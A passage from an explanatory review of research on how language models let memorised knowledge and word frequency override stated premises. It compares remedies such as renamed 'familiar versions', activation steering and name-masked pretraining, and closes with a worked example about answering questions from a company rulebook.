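| GPT-3.5, familiar versions | 35.5 | 56.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, original names | 36.7 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, type labels | 35.1 | 70.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, familiar versions | 50.9 | 69.6 | 23.8 |

Familiar versions worked better overall than masking the names with type labels. Compared with the original names, they also cut the gap between the last two columns by about 35 points in both models. For Llama, two-thirds of the reduction came from better results where attestation misleads. For GPT-3.5, nearly three-quarters came from worse results where attestation helps, so it improved less than the smaller gap suggests.

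Like entailment-graph training, the method increased reliance on word frequency. On the 220 questions where the frequency rule gives the wrong answer, the normalised AUC fell from 29.4 to 20.8 for GPT-3.5 and from 47.9 to 42.3 for Llama. On the 972 where the rule is right, it rose by about 20 points for each model. The researchers suggest that the popular names in the new versions may have amplified the bias. Another possible reason is that general statements are true of more things than specific ones, so a hypothesis with general, common wording will often be true in the new cases whether or not it follows from the premise.

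With the original names, both models did better on questions where the frequency rule gives the wrong answer. McKenna and colleagues found the opposite in older models, as did Cheng and colleagues in Llama-3-70B itself. The prompts contained no solved examples, which may explain the difference. The difference suggests that frequency bias depends considerably on how researchers prompt the model.

The method needs no training, but it takes a lot of computing time. Running it with Llama on 1,784 questions took about 109 hours of GPU time (computing time on a graphics processor), or nearly four minutes per question. Writing the new premises took about 100 of those hours. With two versions per question, Llama scored 46.8, so a variant that uses less computing time keeps most of the gain.

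### Changing the model's internal activity or its corpus

Another remedy, activation steering, changes a model's internal activity while it runs. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* found that the internal directions for "valid" and "true" had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers then built vectors (lists of numbers) to separate the two directions. Adding these to the model's internal activity reduced belief bias and improved accuracy. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) also reports success with steering, including versions that adapt to the input. Both studies used syllogisms. Steering also requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies do not normally give customers.

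*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) used a program to replace the names in every pre-training document with placeholders that show the type of thing named and stay the same throughout a document. Models trained on this text, whatever their size, did little better than chance on factual questions when given no supporting document. This is strong evidence that models need the names in the corpus to recall such facts.

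The drawback is that the model lacks that knowledge, which most users want it to have. The removal is also incomplete. The program found only about 87% of names in a check of 50 documents, and a description can identify someone without a name. Since the predicates remain in the text, there is no reason to expect the method to reduce relative frequency bias.

### Larger and newer models

No one appears to have published tests of entailment-graph training, familiar versions or causality-aware post-training on a leading model from 2026. More recent studies show that such models still have trouble reasoning from premises that conflict with what they have learned.

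*The Illusion of What If* (2026) gave six models open-ended questions about the consequences of counterfactual premises. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11. The study also measured premise drift, in which an answer departs from the premise it was supposed to assume, and found rates of 14.5% for GPT-5.5 and 38.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These rates do not measure attestation bias, because a model can lose track of a premise in a long answer without replacing it with a memorised fact.

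Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a study of this kind of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the rules in a question contradicted what it had memorised, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper calls this "definitive evidence" of reciting instead of reasoning, but that is too strong, since both models still answered more than a third of the altered questions correctly.

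### Answering questions from documents

Consider again the company that uses a model to answer questions about its staff rulebook. The rulebook says that staff who work on a public holiday receive a day off later, and an employee asks whether they also receive double pay. The correct reply is that the rulebook does not mention double pay, but the model may say yes because many employers offer it.

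Supplying evidence would not be enough here. Full profiles nearly eliminated the errors about scientists because they contained the decisive fact, but the rulebook is already in the prompt and does not address the question. Masking names would not help much either, because the misleading association is with holiday work in general, not with a named company.

Masking is more promising for questions about particular people or organisations, but it can make a document harder to reason about. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models reasoned significantly less accurately when fictitious names replaced all the real ones. In further tests with Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, replacing only some of the names reduced accuracy more than replacing all of them, though accuracy partly recovered once more than half were replaced. The study attributes this to conflict between the altered statements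 and the names the model still recognises. A masking program that misses one name in eight could create the same conflict.

Causality-aware post-training is a poor fit for questions about a rule peculiar to one company, because it would remove the wording that the answer depends on. Familiar versions are also a poor fit, because they need a short premise about two things and such a rule has no well-known equivalents for a model to list.

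Of the trained remedies, the entailment-graph method comes closest to what the company needs. A model fine-tuned this way could check each sentence of a draft answer against the rulebook and reject any the text does not support. But Cheng and colleagues used short statements with two names for training, and the method improved small models much more than a large one. Before relying on it, the company would need to test it on real rules, including questions the rulebook does not answer. Step-by-step prompting is easier to try, and the gains on PrOntoQA suggest it would help most when a rule is stated clearly but differs from common practice.

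*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) does the opposite, training models to keep to what they know when the supplied text is wrong. On questions the model could already answer unaided, this improved results with incorrect passages by an average of 22.89% over a standard form of reinforcement learning. Such training would suit a general search assistant, which may retrieve unreliable pages, but it would be harmful for the rulebook, because the company's rule is the correct answer even when every other employer does something different.
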